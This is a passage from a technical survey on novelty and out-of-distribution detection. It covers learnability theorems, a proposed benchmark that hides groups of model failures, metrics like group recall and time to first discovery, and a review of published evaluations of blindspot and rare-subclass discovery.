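Overlap is not the only obstacle. Suppose normal readings spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a fault always returns one exact value that normal readings never take. The reference data miss almost every exact value in the range, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the faulty value from normal values it has yet to see. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use this kind of example to prove that lack of overlap is not enough. This remains true even if the amount of reference data needed may vary from one distribution to another. They then identify stronger assumptions that are enough:

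| Assumption | A rule that eventually works |
|---|---|
| Every novelty lies more than a known distance from all normal data | Accept inputs within that distance of a reference input |
| No overlap, and the density of novelties has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Accept inputs in small balls around the reference inputs |
| No overlap, and the density of normal data has such a limit | Accept regions where the estimated normal density is high enough |
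| No overlap, and normal data have a density and fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | Accept inputs inside the smallest convex region that contains the reference data |

Under the first three assumptions, one fixed amount of reference data is enough for every permitted distribution if the normal data also lie within a region of known size, but no fixed amount is enough under the fourth.

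The required amounts of reference data can be impractical in high dimensions. On the panel of 1,000 sensors, a normal input lies about 31.6 from the centre, but the farthest of 62,500 reference panels typically reaches only about 4 in the direction of that input. The input therefore lies outside the convex region around the reference data, so the last rule would reject practically every normal panel. The distance rule also fails, because its radius would have to be at least 41 to accept a typical normal panel, and it would then also accept the dead panel, which is only about 31.6 from the reference data.

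For common neural-network detectors, Fang and colleagues prove that if normal data and novelties do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a small colour photograph has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, so the theorem has little practical use. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector. Detection is learnable in suitable cases when novelties are clearly separate from normal data, but Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near novelties as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri answer part of that question for smooth densities.

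These theorems concern detectors that learn from reference data alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) connects this setting to research from the 1980s on learning a category only from its members. The theorems don't rule out batch comparisons, because a batch with enough faulty readings would show whether the fault adds or subtracts 2, which the reference data doesn't show.

### A test with hidden groups

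Since theory can't say which method will find a particular group of failures, the choice needs an experiment. The usual benchmark, with one whole data set as the novelties, doesn't test whether a method finds several small groups among many normal inputs. A fairer comparison would work as follows:

1. Take data with known groups and correct answers. Remove whole groups from the reference data, and from the data used to train the model, the embedding and the detector.
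2. Confirm that the model fails on the hidden groups. Also hide some groups that it handles correctly, and include familiar groups on which it fails.
3. Mix the hidden groups into a large stream of normal inputs at a realistic rate.
4. Vary the groups' size, their distance from normal data and the dimension of the embedding, one at a time.
5. Give every method the same embedding where possible, the same clustering step and the same number of reviews.
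6. Repeat the test without any hidden groups, to count the false groups that each method reports.

Researchers should measure distance in an embedding separate from the detector's, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did with CLIP, because a detector has an advantage on groups that are far away in its own embedding. When they vary the number of dimensions, they should test noisy and informative coordinates separately.

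Group recall, the share of hidden groups found, can differ greatly from the share of novelties flagged. Suppose 200 novelties consist of one group of 160 and ten groups of four. A detector that flags only the large group catches 80% of the novelties but finds one group in 11. A detector that flags 40 members of the large group and three of each small group catches only 35% of the novelties but finds all 11 groups. The test needs a rule for when a group counts as found, for example that most members of a reported cluster belong to the group and reviewers have confirmed at least three failures in the cluster.

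Cluster purity is the share of a reported cluster that comes from its most common hidden group. A method can raise it by splitting groups into tiny clusters, so it should always be reported with group recall. Time to first discovery is the number of reviews needed to find the first confirmed failure from a hidden group. It matters most when a failure is dangerous and one clear example is enough to start an investigation.

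Random review provides a minimum standard for a detector. If a group has 20 members in a million inputs, a reviewer who picks at random will see the first after about 47,600 reviews on average, and has a 2% chance of seeing any within 1,000. Covering every group takes much longer, because it depends mostly on when the rarest one appears. *FOMO* (2021), a study of document searches in lawsuits, put categorised web pages in 2,000 random orders and counted how many pages had to be reviewed to see all 64 topics. It took as many as 5,124,553.

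Low-confidence review, in which reviewers check the inputs where the model's confidence is lowest, is a tougher baseline. It needs neither reference data nor a separate detector. A novelty detector that finds no more failure groups than this baseline has not justified the extra work it requires, even if its AUROC for novelty is higher.

The review budget should count every label a method uses, including those for choosing thresholds or cluster settings. The test also needs many hidden groups. If a method finds seven out of ten hidden groups, the 95% confidence interval for its group recall runs from about 35% to 93%, however many inputs the groups contain.

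### Published evaluations that come closest

Several studies have used parts of this test. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) comes closest in its use of planted failures. It introduces SpotCheck, which generates artificial images for a model that must decide whether a square is present. The researchers induce the model to fail on images with chosen combinations of features, so they know every group of images that a method should find. The methods' performance depended on the number of groups, how specifically features defined each group, and the methods' own settings. Trends from the artificial images also held on a large collection of photographs.

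*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) repeated the SpotCheck test to compare its method with PlaneSpot. The test measures the discovery rate (group recall) and a false discovery rate for the groups. But SpotCheck compares slice-discovery methods, so it does not test the search for rare failures in an unlabelled stream or compare density methods with point-wise detectors on that task.

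*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* controls the difficulty of detection more systematically. The 2015 study built benchmarks from 19 source data sets and varied how common the anomalies were, how hard each was to distinguish, how tightly they clustered, and how many irrelevant features there were. Most of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the results. The benchmarks cover much of the fourth step above, but their anomalies are not failures of a deployed model, and the study scores individual points instead of counting the groups found.

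*Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (2026) withholds all labels for some diagnoses. It usually treats the more common half of the diagnoses as known and the rarer half as novel, then mixes both in the unlabelled data. This setup imitates medical practice, where labels tend to cover common diseases. It tests whether an algorithm can discover new diagnoses, but not whether an existing classifier fails on them.

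The best measures of review effort come from research on choosing examples to label. *Cold PAWS* (2023) gives each method up to 100 labels and counts how many of 20 randomly started runs, for each data set and budget, select at least one image from every class. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020), which looks for rare meanings of words, plots the share of classes seen against the number of examples drawn. Standard methods needed far more examples to reach the rare classes than methods that started from an example of the target, which isn't available for an unforeseen failure.

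*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) trains a classifier for each of 153 concepts in a large photograph collection, with a limit of 2,000 labels. It measures average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the right images first. For rope, labelling random images gave 0.29, while a targeted search gave 0.80. For bowed string instruments, both gave 0.72. The largest connected group of neighbours in the embedding held 92% of the hurdling images but only 59% of the rope images, so even a category with a clear name can split into separate clusters. Someone names each concept before the search begins, so these results do not measure the discovery of unknown groups.

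*Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) scores each image by how common its kind is within its class, then shows human reviewers only the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring images. Twenty volunteers, working in nine small groups, described features that appeared only in the low-scoring set. One was light fur in cats, and random samples of 25 cat images contained an average of only 2.3 light-coloured cats. The study also compared its score with a review of misclassified images and concluded that the score was necessary to find the rare cats. These subclasses were rare in the training data but not absent from it. Because the study did not hide a known set of subclasses, it cannot show how many others the volunteers missed.
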